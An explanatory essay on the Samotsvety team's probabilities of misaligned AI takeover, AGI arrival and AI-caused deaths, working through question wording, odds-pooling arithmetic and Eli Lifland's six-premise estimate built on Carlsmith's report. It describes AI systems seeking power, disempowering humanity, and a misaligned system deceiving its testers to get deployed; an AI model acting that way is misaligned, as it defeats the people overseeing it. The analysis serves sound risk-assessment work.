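# The Samotsvety forecasting team's probabilities of AI catastrophe

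## The Samotsvety team and the terms of its AI forecasts

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters who estimate the probabilities of events in politics and technology, mostly over periods of a year or less. It has published forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence three times, and these look much further ahead. In September 2022 it put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, provided that no other catastrophe comes first. In such a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend would permanently take power from humanity. In January 2023 Samotsvety estimated a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2041. In October 2024 it put the chance that AI directly kills more than a million people in any one of the following ten years at 10%. As of May 2026, the feed of the team's blog listed no later AI forecast.

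The three forecasts are answers to different questions, with different conditions, from groups of forecasters that only partly overlap. They are hard to use mainly because of their wording.

### Recruitment and preparation

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started the group as a team on Foretell, a forecasting platform later renamed INFER. Users of such platforms assign probabilities to questions with a definite answer and a closing date, and are scored once the answer is known. The team came first in Foretell's 2020 and 2021 seasons. Its founders then invited others with strong records and sensible comments, mostly from the public site Good Judgment Open and a few from INFER and Metaculus, another large platform. Other strong forecasters joined through social connections. Lifland, who wrote up the 2022 forecasts, acknowledges that recruiting through social connections tilted the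 group towards effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, where worry about AI is common. Of the eleven people who answered in 2022, five had not been closely involved in that movement before they joined.

Samotsvety's *Team achievements* profiles sixteen members, including a doctoral student in machine learning, a finance professional, a former public health doctor and a philosopher by training. It lists four of the eleven who answered in 2022 as superforecasters, a title given to people with top records in tournaments run by Philip Tetlock's projects or the company Good Judgment. Any comparison between Samotsvety and superforecasters is therefore between overlapping groups.

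The membership also changed between exercises. Eight people submitted dates for AGI in 2023, and seven contributed to the 2024 catastrophe forecasts, six of whom gave a figure for AI. Judging by the acknowledgements, only Tolga Bilge, Jonathan Mann, Lifland and Sempere took part all three times. The 2022 and 2023 groups were nearly identical, but the 2024 group was different, so any difference between its answers and the earlier ones may be partly due to the change in members.

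The team relied on one long report to prepare, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. It sets out a six-premise argument that AI systems might seek power, escape human control and cause a catastrophe by 2070. Most of the 2022 forecasters had at least read the report, while those short of time may only have skimmed it or watched a recorded presentation. The group discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five of them also had some expertise in AI, by a modest standard. Lifland gives his own background as an example. He researched adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool) in his last undergraduate year, then took a job applying AI to open-ended reasoning. The forecasters were better prepared than most survey respondents, but all eleven had recently studied the same argument,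 so their answers are probably less independent than eleven separate investigations would be.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The 2022 write-up does not define "misaligned AI takeover", but Carlsmith's report describes much the same event, which he calls disempowerment. Flaws in their objectives lead AI systems to seek power in ways nobody intended, until more or less all of humanity has permanently lost its power. Carlsmith allows that people might one day knowingly choose to share power with AI systems, which would not be a takeover because it would be intended.

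Existential catastrophe is a wider category. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by which he means an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. He acknowledges that the boundaries are unclear. If "potential" means the best future still open to us, a permanent totalitarian regime might not destroy it, since the regime could always reform if it wanted to. But learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as a catastrophe if "potential" means the expected value of the future. Carlsmith does not resolve this, so two forecasters who imagine the same future could classify it differently.

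Extinction, the death of every human being, is one kind of existential catastrophe. The 2024 question instead uses a threshold for deaths, which an event can pass without permanently damaging humanity's prospects. Some invented cases show how the terms differ.

| Invented case | Misaligned takeover | Existential catastrophe | Extinction | Over a million AI deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
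| AI systems take control for good without bloodshed, and people live on with no say | Yes | On most views | No | No |
| A small group uses obedient AI to make its dictatorship permanent | No | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| A sect uses AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI-designed weapon kills three million people in one year of a war, and the world recovers | No | No | No | Yes |

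A bloodless takeover counts as a catastrophe "on most views" rather than all, because someone could expect the new rulers to build an excellent future. Carlsmith therefore makes the step from disempowerment to catastrophe a separate premise. He gives little credence to one reason for such optimism, the idea that sufficiently intelligent systems will all arrive at the right values because those values are right.

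The 2022 survey asked separately about AI takeover and existential catastrophe from AI. Lifland notes that the second question covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes. He gives most weight to takeovers, but other catastrophes were not negligible for him, and he guesses that the same was true for several of the other forecasters. The catastrophe question came from the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Two weeks after the survey appeared, the foundation's Future Fund published a narrower version of the question. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead and colleagues (2022) asked about extinction or drastic loss of potential "due to loss of control of AGI", and treated the concentration of power in human hands as a separate problem. A permanent AI-backed dictatorship would therefore count towards Samotsvety's figure but not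 towards the Future Fund's.

In its 2024 forecasts, Samotsvety let a single event count in every category it fit. For example, a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. Adding those probabilities together would count the same deaths several times.

### What counts as advanced AI

The forecasts also use four different milestones for AI itself. The condition on the 25% figure refers to APS-AI, Carlsmith's term for systems with three properties:

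- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the physical environment.

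Carlsmith gives AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as an example of a system that plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. In another example, a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not necessarily an agentic planner, since it may not be producing the plan to advance an objective of its own. The definition does not require human-level ability in every area. Carlsmith deliberately erred towards including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening.

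Transformative AI, or TAI, is defined by its effects rather than its properties. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, then also at Open Philanthropy, and means AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. A strategically aware planner that hacks better than any human but never leaves a sealed laboratory would be APS-AI but not TAI. Conversely, many specialised tools that do no planning might together automate most of industry and research, which would be TAI without APS-AI. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously as a reason an automated economy might not need the dangerous kind of system.

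"AGI" has two meanings in these forecasts, which are easy to confuse. The 2022 survey used the Future Fund's economic definition. Beckstead asks the reader to imagine a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, and companies can consist entirely of AI managers and AI workers. Under this definition, AGI exists once AI systems power a transformation as profound as the one that world would see, even if they don't replace people in every job. AGI also counts as developed if AI causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's future, whatever happened to economic growth beforehand.

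The 2023 update took its definition of AGI from a Metaculus question about an adversarial Turing test. In a Turing test, judges converse with a hidden machine and hidden humans and try to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judges make a good-faith effort to unmask the machine, and the humans do the same to show that they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. Samotsvety set the human standard at a person in the top 5% for answering general and specialised questions, with access to experts on various topics. It counted AGI as arriving when the first system capable of passing is developed.

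A system could run most of the world's companies and still have an odd style that any alert judge would recognise within minutes. It would be AGI under the economic definition but not under a literal reading of the Turing test. A system that passes the test but costs $10,000 an hour to run might be AGI under the 2023 definition and change the economy very little. Samotsvety saw the first problem and told its forecasters to apply the definition "in spirit". This avoids silly edge cases but leaves each forecaster to decide what the spirit is.

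### What the probabilities are conditional on

All these numbers are subjective probabilities. Beckstead explains the Future Fund's probabilities as fair betting odds, at which one would be roughly indifferent between betting for a claim and betting against it. Samotsvety's can be understood the same way.

Several of them are also conditional. The probability of A given B is the share of the B-worlds in which A happens as well:

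P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The takeover question includes the condition "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". For example, if a nuclear war or a pandemic wrecked civilisation before anyone built APS-AI in 100 of 1,000 equally likely futures, the forecast would cover only the other 900. If 225 of those contained a takeover by 2100, the conditional probability would be 25% (225/900) and the unconditional probability 22.5% (225/1,000). The 900 would include futures in which civilisation survives but doesn't build APS-AI by 2100, so the 25% already accounts for the chance that the technology doesn't arrive by then.

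The question about existential catastrophe is different because it assumes that someone develops AGI by 2070, which excludes futures where AGI comes later or never. If, for illustration, AGI by 2070 has a probability of 60%, and catastrophe given AGI by 2070 has a probability of 30%, then the probability that both happen is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. Two people who quote 30% and 18% may therefore agree completely. The survey's wording also sets a deadline for AGI but not for the catastrophe, which could come after 2070.

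### How the answers become one figure

For the 2022 aggregates, Lifland dropped the single most extreme forecast at each end and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p). For n forecasters with odds o₁ to oₙ, the pooled odds G and the pooled probability P are:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

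P = G / (1 + G)

Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another 50%. Their odds are 1/9 and 1. The product is 1/9 and its square root is 1/3, so the pooled probability is (1/3)/(4/3), or 25%. An ordinary average would give 30%.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds, rather than of the probabilities, keeps the pooled forecasts consistent. If two people give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, the pooled forecast is 25%. Their probabilities that it will not happen, 90% and 50%, pool to 75%, so the two results add up to 100%. The geometric means of the probabilities would be about 22% and 67%, which do not. Pooling odds also responds more to confident forecasts than the ordinary average does. If one person says 10% and the other lowers their forecast from 1% to 0.1%, the pooled result falls from 3.2% to 1.0%, while the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to about 5.1%.

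Forecasters disagree about whether that sensitivity is a virtue. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who say 10% and 1%, when the listener has no idea which to trust. (Averaging log odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.) If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be that one, the laws of probability give 5.5%, the plain average. The case for averaging log odds is better when each forecaster has part of the evidence and none is simply right. Samotsvety's situation seems to be some mixture of the two, and it is not obvious which rule suits it best.

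Dropping the highest and lowest answers guards against the rule's main weakness. If the first example had two more forecasters, one at 0.01% and one at 60%, the near-zero answer would lower the pooled estimate to 6% without trimming. With trimming, the estimate would return to 25%. But the person at 0.01% may know something, and trimming discards that information too. It also removes a large share of the answers in small groups. Eleven answers are reduced to nine, and if Lifland treated the separate group of five in the same way, as his description suggests, each of that group's aggregates comes from three people.

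The choice of averaging rule matters more when the forecasters disagree more. In 2023 Samotsvety published both kinds of average for the chance of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the two never differed by more than about one percentage point. The 2022 answers on takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so the choice of rule could change that result considerably. Nobody outside the team can check by how much, because Samotsvety did not publish the individual answers.

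## The September 2022 survey of eleven forecasters

The survey grew out of a book review. Lifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, criticised the philosopher William MacAskill for putting the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at only about 3%. As one reason for a higher figure, Lifland mentioned that when Samotsvety discussed Carlsmith's report, almost all the forecasters seemed to give at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. He had expected a lot of scepticism. A reader, Peter Wildeford, asked whether the team could share its numbers. The FTX Foundation had separately asked for forecasts on three questions. Lifland put all five questions into one survey, and Samotsvety published the results on 9 September 2022.

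| Question | Assumes no earlier catastrophe? | All eleven, pooled | Five who were not highly-engaged EAs before joining, pooled | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | Yes (none before APS-AI) | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | Yes (none before TAI) | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | No | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
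| AGI within 20 years | No | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | No | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

The last three questions came from the FTX Foundation and use its economic definition of AGI. Each range runs from the lowest answer to the highest, including the two that Lifland dropped before pooling.

The questions' wording doesn't rule out an earlier disaster. This makes little difference to the catastrophe question, because supposing that AGI arrives by 2070 already means supposing that nothing prevented it. It matters more for the probabilities of AGI by the two dates, because forecasters who think a nuclear war or a pandemic might wreck civilisation first have to lower their answers. This probably explains part of the gap between 81% for TAI by 2100 and 73% for AGI by the same year. If TAI and AGI were the same milestone, these figures would imply a chance of about 10% that a catastrophe happens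 first (1 − 73/81), as would the subgroup's figures (1 − 77/86).

But the two milestones differ slightly. The FTX Foundation's AGI has to transform the world as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would, which is arguably a higher bar than TAI's, another industrial revolution. At least one forecaster gave the two very different probabilities, since someone gave TAI 99.5% and nobody gave AGI more than 80%.

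### The missing answers and reasons

Samotsvety published no individual answers to the survey and no group rationale. Lifland said the forecasters did not have time to write up their reasons. He named the ten other participants, but only his own view is public. His review gives 35% for takeover and 80% for TAI by 2100, with an argument for each.

David Johnston pointed out, in the discussion under the prize announcement by Beckstead and colleagues, that a probability without reasons is a poor guide to what anyone should do. One person might put takeover at 50% because they have no idea and treat both outcomes as equally likely. Another might reach 50% because they see even odds that more capable AI eventually ends in disaster unless it is highly aligned with human aims. The second person has reason to want AI development locked down until people understand it better, while the first has no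 particular policy to recommend. Samotsvety's 25% could come from either kind of reasoning or a mixture of the two.

### What trimming did to the figures

Each pooled figure for the whole team comes from nine answers. Since the ranges reveal the two that Lifland removed, anyone can put them back. For takeover, the steps are:

- Pooled odds of the middle nine: 0.25/0.75 = 0.333
- Odds of the lowest answer: 0.03/0.97 = 0.031
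- Odds of the highest answer: 0.915/0.085 = 10.76
- Pooled odds of all eleven: (0.333⁹ × 0.031 × 10.76)^(1/11) = 0.368
- Pooled probability of all eleven: 0.368/1.368 = 27%

Including the highest and lowest answers raises the figure because the highest is further from the rest. Its odds of 10.76 are about 32 times the pooled odds of the middle nine, while the lowest answer's odds of 0.031 are about one-eleventh of them. For existential catastrophe, the middle nine have pooled odds of 0.613, or 38%, and the two dropped answers have odds of 0.042 and 49. Pooling all eleven gives odds of (0.613⁹ × 0.042 × 49)^(1/11) = 0.715, or 42%.

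The same calculation works for the other three questions. The last column below measures disagreement by dividing the odds of the highest answer by the odds of the lowest.

| Question | Published figure (nine answers) | With all eleven answers | Highest odds divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by 2100 | 25% | 27% | about 350 |
| TAI by 2100 | 81% | 84% | about 240 |
| Catastrophe given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 42% | about 1,200 |
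| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 32% | 21 |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 72% | 5 |

Trimming therefore made the team look slightly less worried than it was, but the difference of two to four percentage points is small compared with the disagreement among its members.

Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean of odds could have made a bigger difference. The published figures imply that the ordinary average of all eleven answers was between 29% and about 41%. It would be lowest if all nine middle forecasters said exactly 25%, and highest if roughly half of them were near 3% and the others near 87%. Lifland mentioned that on a few of the questions, there were one or two outliers at each end and the other answers were relatively close together. If takeover was one of those questions, the ordinary average was probably closer to 29%.

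### The subgroup of five

Lifland pooled the subgroup's forecasts separately to reduce concern about in-group bias. Most of its members had hardly engaged with effective altruism before joining Samotsvety, and one agreed with the movement's ideas but was not involved in the community. Several had become more involved by the time they answered, so the subgroup is an imperfect comparison.

The subgroup's figures are also sensitive to individual answers, since each may be based on only three people's. If one of those three had said 30% for takeover instead of 10%, and that answer had stayed among the middle three, the subgroup's figure would have risen from 14% to about 20%. The same change by one of the middle nine in the whole team would have raised the team's figure only from 25% to 28%.

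Even so, the subgroup and the other six forecasters probably did differ, and by more than the published 14% and 25% suggest, because the 25% includes the subgroup's own answers. If Lifland did not trim the subgroup's answers, removing them from the total for all eleven leaves a pooled figure of about 42% for the other six. If he did trim them, the figure for the six could be anywhere from 27% to 49%, depending on the two hidden answers. Even at 27%, the forecasters who came from effective altruism put takeover at nearly twice the subgroup's figure.

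The subgroup had no special doubts about the technology. It gave slightly higher probabilities than the whole team to TAI and AGI by 2100, and a somewhat lower one to AGI within 20 years. The disagreement is mainly about what happens once advanced AI exists. If a takeover by 2100 requires TAI by 2100, dividing one probability by the other gives a rough chance of takeover given TAI:

- All eleven: 25/81 = 31%
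- The subgroup: 14/86 = 16%

So the subgroup considered TAI slightly more likely than the whole team did, and about half as dangerous.

These ratios are approximate. The two questions exclude slightly different catastrophes, and Lifland may have dropped different people from each. Pooling two sets of answers and then dividing can also give a different result from dividing each person's answers and then pooling. For example, if one forecaster gives TAI 99% and takeover 90%, and another gives 50% and 5%, their own probabilities of takeover given TAI are 91% and 10%, which pool to 51%. But pooling their answers to the original questions first gives 91% for TAI and 41% for takeover, a ratio of 45%. With answers as spread out as Samotsvety's, an error of several percentage points would not be surprising, but it would take a much larger error to close the gap between 31% and 16%.

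### The share of the risk that comes from takeover

The 38% covers every kind of existential catastrophe that AI might cause. Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism (a view that gives great moral weight to the long-term future), estimated that AI takeover accounts for roughly four fifths of it. A footnote disclosed that one of the newsletter's authors was a member of Samotsvety.

The newsletter originally gave a share of two thirds (25/38). Lifland pointed out in the comments that the 38% assumes AGI has been developed, whereas the 25% includes futures in which AGI is never developed. He replaced the 25% with the 31% for takeover given TAI, which gives a share of about 82% (0.31/0.38).

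The arithmetic is right, but it treats several different things as equal. Two of the differences probably make the share too low:

- The takeover question stops at 2100, while the catastrophe could come at any time after AGI.
- AGI by 2070 leaves at least thirty years for a takeover before 2100, while TAI by 2100 might arrive in 2095 and leave five. The chance of takeover by 2100 is therefore probably higher given AGI by 2070 than the 31% suggests.

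However, the calculation may overstate the share because it counts every takeover as an existential catastrophe, and some forecasters may have thought that a few would turn out well. The share also depends on which forecasters' answers are included. It falls to about 77% with the extreme answers restored, and is about 71% (16/23) for the subgroup. "Most of it" is a safe reading of the survey, and four fifths is a reasonable guess at the share.

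### Why the answers were so far apart

The forecasters agreed much more closely on when AGI would arrive than on whether AI would be catastrophic. The highest odds for AGI by 2100 were only five times the lowest, compared with about 1,200 times for existential catastrophe. The probabilities of existential catastrophe ranged from 4% to 98%, which covers almost every position in the public debate. The odds for TAI by 2100 also varied widely, but much of that spread comes from the top answer of 99.5%, or odds of 199 to 1.

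Samotsvety's forecasters agreed more closely on at least one other long-range question. In the review that led to the survey, Lifland reported that five of them gave probabilities of 1% to 10% for economic stagnation this century, with a pooled probability of 5%. The highest odds were 11 times the lowest. Five estimates will usually span a narrower range than eleven, but the smaller group can hardly explain the whole difference in spread.

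When a reader asked about the wide ranges, Lifland replied that they seemed common on questions this difficult. He thought large differences often came from deep disagreements in intuition that are very hard to resolve. He said a narrow range would have worried him more, because it might mean that the forecasters were anchoring on one another's numbers. This is a fair point, but a wide range wouldn't reassure a sceptical reader either. Although it suggests that the forecasters thought for themselves, it also means that at least one of the extreme answers must be badly wrong.

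Another commenter observed that even one person's estimate can vary a lot, and quoted a footnote from Carlsmith's report saying that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations were salient to him. Some of the spread in the survey may come from similar shifts, in which case the same eleven people might have given noticeably different answers a month later. A reader also asked how uncertain the forecasters were about their own figures. Lifland, who could speak only for himself, said that with more reflection and discussion his estimate for takeover might end up anywhere between 10% and 90%.

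One exchange does give some idea of what could change the forecasters' minds. A reader asked whether any consensus among AI experts, such as a consensus against AGI by 2070, would move the team's forecasts by ten percentage points. Yagudin answered with examples from the NLP Community Metasurvey, a recent survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language:

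- Only 17% of the researchers agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in their field. This surprised Yagudin and moved him somewhat towards later AGI and lower risk. It clashed with an argument for early AGI that he had taken seriously, on which today's methods would suffice if they had vastly more computing power.
- 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, and 58% that understanding its potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field. Yagudin said that much higher or lower numbers would probably have changed his views.
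- 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Yagudin found this hard to interpret, because respondents seemed to have understood the question in very different ways. Some had in mind a malfunction that launches weapons, which has little to do with AI seeking power.

Yagudin did not say how much the 17% had changed his view, so his comment does not give a forecast. It shows that he treated researchers' opinions as evidence about the technology but was less sure what they implied about the danger. Lifland was harder to persuade. He put the probability of AGI by 2100 at 80%, barring an earlier catastrophe. He thought a survey alone would lower his estimate to 70% only if the experts' average was about 25%, or about 10% if their answers still varied wildly with the wording of the question.

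### The Future Fund's own probabilities

The Future Fund offered prizes for published analysis that would change its mind about almost the same questions. Beckstead stated a current position on each question, which he described as his own rather than the whole team's. He also set thresholds for each probability, and the fund promised $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved a probability that far.

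| Question | Beckstead | Prize thresholds | Samotsvety, all eleven | Samotsvety, subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% and 35% | about 31% | about 16% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% and 45% | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% only | 73% | 77% |

The two AGI questions match closely because they use the same definition, and "the next 20 years" from September 2022 ends only a few months before January 2043. The catastrophe questions differ because Beckstead counted only disasters due to loss of control. The closest equivalent in the survey is the rough probability of takeover given TAI, so the first row uses the derived 31% and 16% instead of the published 38% and 23%.

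On this comparison, Samotsvety as a whole was about twice as worried as Beckstead, and the subgroup was almost exactly as worried as he was. That agreement is only limited evidence, because the 16% is a ratio of two fragile figures and because Beckstead and the subgroup had both drawn on Carlsmith's report. Beckstead found Carlsmith's estimates reasonable, though he thought the final probability was perhaps somewhat low.

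Samotsvety also expected AGI sooner than Beckstead did. Beckstead described his probability per year as falling steadily to about half its starting value by the end of the century. Spreading his 60% over 77 years in this way gives about 1.04% in the first year and about 0.52% in the last. The first 20 years then receive about 19%, close to the 20% he stated. About a third of his probability for the century falls in the first two decades, compared with 44% (32/73) for Samotsvety and 34% (26/77) for the subgroup.

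None of the team's pooled figures would have reached a prize threshold, even if Beckstead had adopted them, but some individual forecasts were well past one. The forecaster who gave 4% to existential catastrophe of any kind must have given 4% or less to the narrower version, which is below the 7% threshold. Another forecaster gave 98%, though on the wider question, and the fund offered $1.5 million for moving its figure above 75%. The answers on AGI within 20 years reached the lower threshold of 10% and far exceeded the upper one of 45%. After spending a few weekly meetings on Carlsmith's report, the team's members still disagreed by more than the shift needed to win $500,000.

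The Future Fund probably never paid out its prizes. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the competition closed, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that payment was now very unlikely. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest, which it called the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's, with $225,000 for six winning essays. It kept the questions about AGI by 2043 and about catastrophe from loss of control given AGI by 2070, but changed the definition of AGI to AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. This definition is based on what the systems can do, while the one in Samotsvety's survey is based on how much they change the world, so the team's 2022 answers do not apply exactly to the later contest.

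## Eli Lifland's argument for a 35% chance of takeover

In his review of MacAskill's book, published eight days before the survey results, Lifland explained why he put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 35%. His figure is ten percentage points above the team's, and the argument is his own rather than the team's. The other ten forecasters had studied the same report by Carlsmith but may have used it quite differently.

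### The six premises

Carlsmith breaks the route to catastrophe into six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS-AI.
2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy it.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
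4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until more or less all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Lifland gives each of the six premises a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, then multiplies these to get the probability that all six are true. The overall probability can therefore be modest even when a later premise has a high one. An 80% chance of disempowerment, for example, applies only if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

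Lifland went through the list twice, moving the deadline to 2100 in the review of MacAskill's book and keeping it at 2070 in a separate review of Carlsmith's report.

| Premise | Lifland, by 2100 | Lifland, by 2070 | Carlsmith, by 2070 (April 2021) | Lifland's 2070 figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% | 65% | 1.0 |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 75% | 40% | 1.9 |
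| High-impact failures | 90% | 90% | 65% | 1.4 |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.0 |
| Product | 35% | 30% | 5% | 5.8 |

Lifland first posted the 2100 result as 40% because he had multiplied the six numbers incorrectly. He corrected the total to 35% without changing the premises, so that figure seems to come mainly from the multiplication. It is the probability of an existential catastrophe through takeover. The probability of takeover itself, which is the product of the first five premises, is 37%.

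Lifland's 80% estimate for timelines, which assumes that no other catastrophe comes first, is close to the team's 81% for TAI by 2100. He is more worried than his teammates about what happens afterwards. Dividing 37% by 80% gives a 46% chance of takeover once APS-AI is feasible, while the team's pooled answers imply a chance of roughly 31% given TAI.

He also gave a 35–40% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, whether or not it follows the six premises. The premises leave out, for example, the deployment of a dangerous system that didn't even look attractive to deploy. His figure is close to the survey's 38% only by coincidence, because the survey assumed AGI by 2070 and he did not. If his 65% for APS-AI by 2070 roughly matches his view on AGI, dividing by it gives a comparable figure of about 54–62%.

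### His reasons for each step

Lifland based his 80% for timelines on a separate argument about TAI, described below. He didn't think his probability would differ much between TAI and APS-AI.

Lifland gave an 85% chance that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems, because he expected them to be much more useful than other systems. He thought that more general systems, and those closer to having the APS properties, had been more effective so far, and he could think only of reasons for that to continue. He also liked an analogy from Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer of Carlsmith's report. Kokotajlo thought APS systems would obviously be useful for some important purposes, just as it was obvious in 1960 that computers would have at least a few important military uses. It had been harder to predict whether battleships would beat aircraft carriers. Carlsmith was a little more doubtful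 about the incentives, mainly because specialised systems might make APS systems unnecessary.

Lifland put the probability that alignment is difficult at 75%. He started from the feeling that it is very hard to control an agent much more capable than yourself, and compared it to a child having to hire an adult to run the child's company. The progress of existing alignment techniques gave him little hope. His biggest hope was that AI systems without the full set of APS properties could help automate alignment research, though he wasn't sure how far this would go. He allowed that alignment might turn out to be fairly easy, but put the chance below 50% that developers could mostly succeed by telling a system to do good things, training it on examples designed to trip it up, and searching for remaining failures.

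Lifland gave a 90% chance of high-impact failures if anyone deploys misaligned APS systems, which seemed to him close to inevitable. He reasoned that if alignment is hard enough for one developer to get it wrong, others will probably get it wrong too, and that even if everyone is careful at first, the systems will become smarter and more numerous.

Lifland's 80% probability of disempowerment depends on what he called a narrow "capabilities target". He thought few systems would be capable enough to help cause a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to take over. He thought disempowerment might still be avoided at this stage if a huge warning shot alerted people to the danger, or if killing everyone turned out to be really hard.

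Lifland gave the last premise 95% because he thought that most of the many possible sets of values, if an AI pursued them to the limit, would leave a world with almost nothing humans value. MacAskill had pointed out that AI agents would carry on some kind of civilisation after a takeover, and called it an open question how good or bad that civilisation would be. Lifland thought it at least 95% likely to be bad. He and Carlsmith agree on this premise, so it doesn't explain the difference between their overall estimates.

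### The two premises behind most of the gap

Lifland's estimate of 30% by 2070 is nearly six times Carlsmith's original 5%. Their differences on alignment difficulty and disempowerment together account for a factor of 3.75, and their differences on incentives and high-impact failures account for a further factor of 1.56. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to above 10% without giving new figures for the premises, so Lifland's estimate was then at most three times Carlsmith's.

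Carlsmith agrees that perfect alignment would be very difficult. His 40% reflects doubt about a weaker requirement he calls practical alignment, under which a system only has to avoid misaligned power-seeking in the situations it will encounter. Developers can influence those situations by monitoring the system and limiting what it can do. They can also train strongly against any power-seeking they observe. Carlsmith is also unsure how often a misaligned system would look safe enough to deploy. To fool its testers, it would have to care about being deployed, expect enough benefit from deployment, and deceive people who are watching for deception. He thinks this combination is possible but fairly specific.

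So Lifland's remark about controlling more capable agents mostly supports something Carlsmith already believes. Lifland also said that a point from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares resonated with him, and it is more relevant to the disagreement. Soares argued that a system may not need to look all that safe, because developers under pressure will convince themselves that it is. He expected the world in general to respond clumsily, and cited Covid as a precedent. Carlsmith puts more trust in regulation, legal liability, fear of public backlash and developers' concern for their own safety. Much of Lifland and Carlsmith's disagreement about alignment difficulty therefore seems to be about how people and institutions behave under pressure. Political forecasters might have as much to offer on that subject as machine learning researchers.

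Carlsmith stresses that a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of human disempowerment. He equates it to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Lifland replies, in effect, that a system able to do that much damage could probably disempower humanity too. This argument is strongest if one very capable system does the damage. But the trillion dollars is a total across all systems, so a thousand separate frauds of a billion dollars each would reach it, even if none of the systems responsible were close to able to overthrow a government. Carlsmith's lower figure looks more reasonable if the damage accumulates that way, and Lifland's if capabilities advance so quickly that the first serious failure involves a system far beyond human control.

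### Why he gave transformative AI 80%

Lifland started with a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, that estimates when enough computing power will be available to train TAI. One of its methods assumes that developers would have to perform as many computations as all the animals in history combined, as if they were copying natural selection. Even on that assumption, the report gives a 50% chance of TAI by 2100, which Lifland treated as a soft lower bound. He gave the report as a whole only limited weight because he thought every method of forecasting AI had serious limitations, and he pointed readers to a critique of the 50% estimate.

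He then gave reasons for going higher. He thought an existing approach, training a system on a wide range of computer tasks with human feedback, was a somewhat plausible route to TAI. He expected difficulties and gave only 10–15% to TAI within ten years, but thought 80 years was a very long time to refine the technique and add computing power and data. He also argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Nvidia and Google had used it to improve chip designs, and language models were making Google's programmers slightly more productive. Finally, he suggested that AI research might be easier to automate than many other kinds of work, because natural selection never optimised humans for it.

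Finally, he considered other people's views. Most reviewers of Carlsmith's report put APS-AI by 2070 above 50%, including some who doubted that the risk was large. Karnofsky had given about 67% to TAI by 2100, before Cotra shortened her timelines. Lifland acknowledged selection effects among the people he consulted. Karnofsky, Cotra and Carlsmith also worked at the same organisation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected people. He settled on 80%, and thought he might end up between 60% and 90% with more reflection.

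### Does multiplying steps make the risk look too small?

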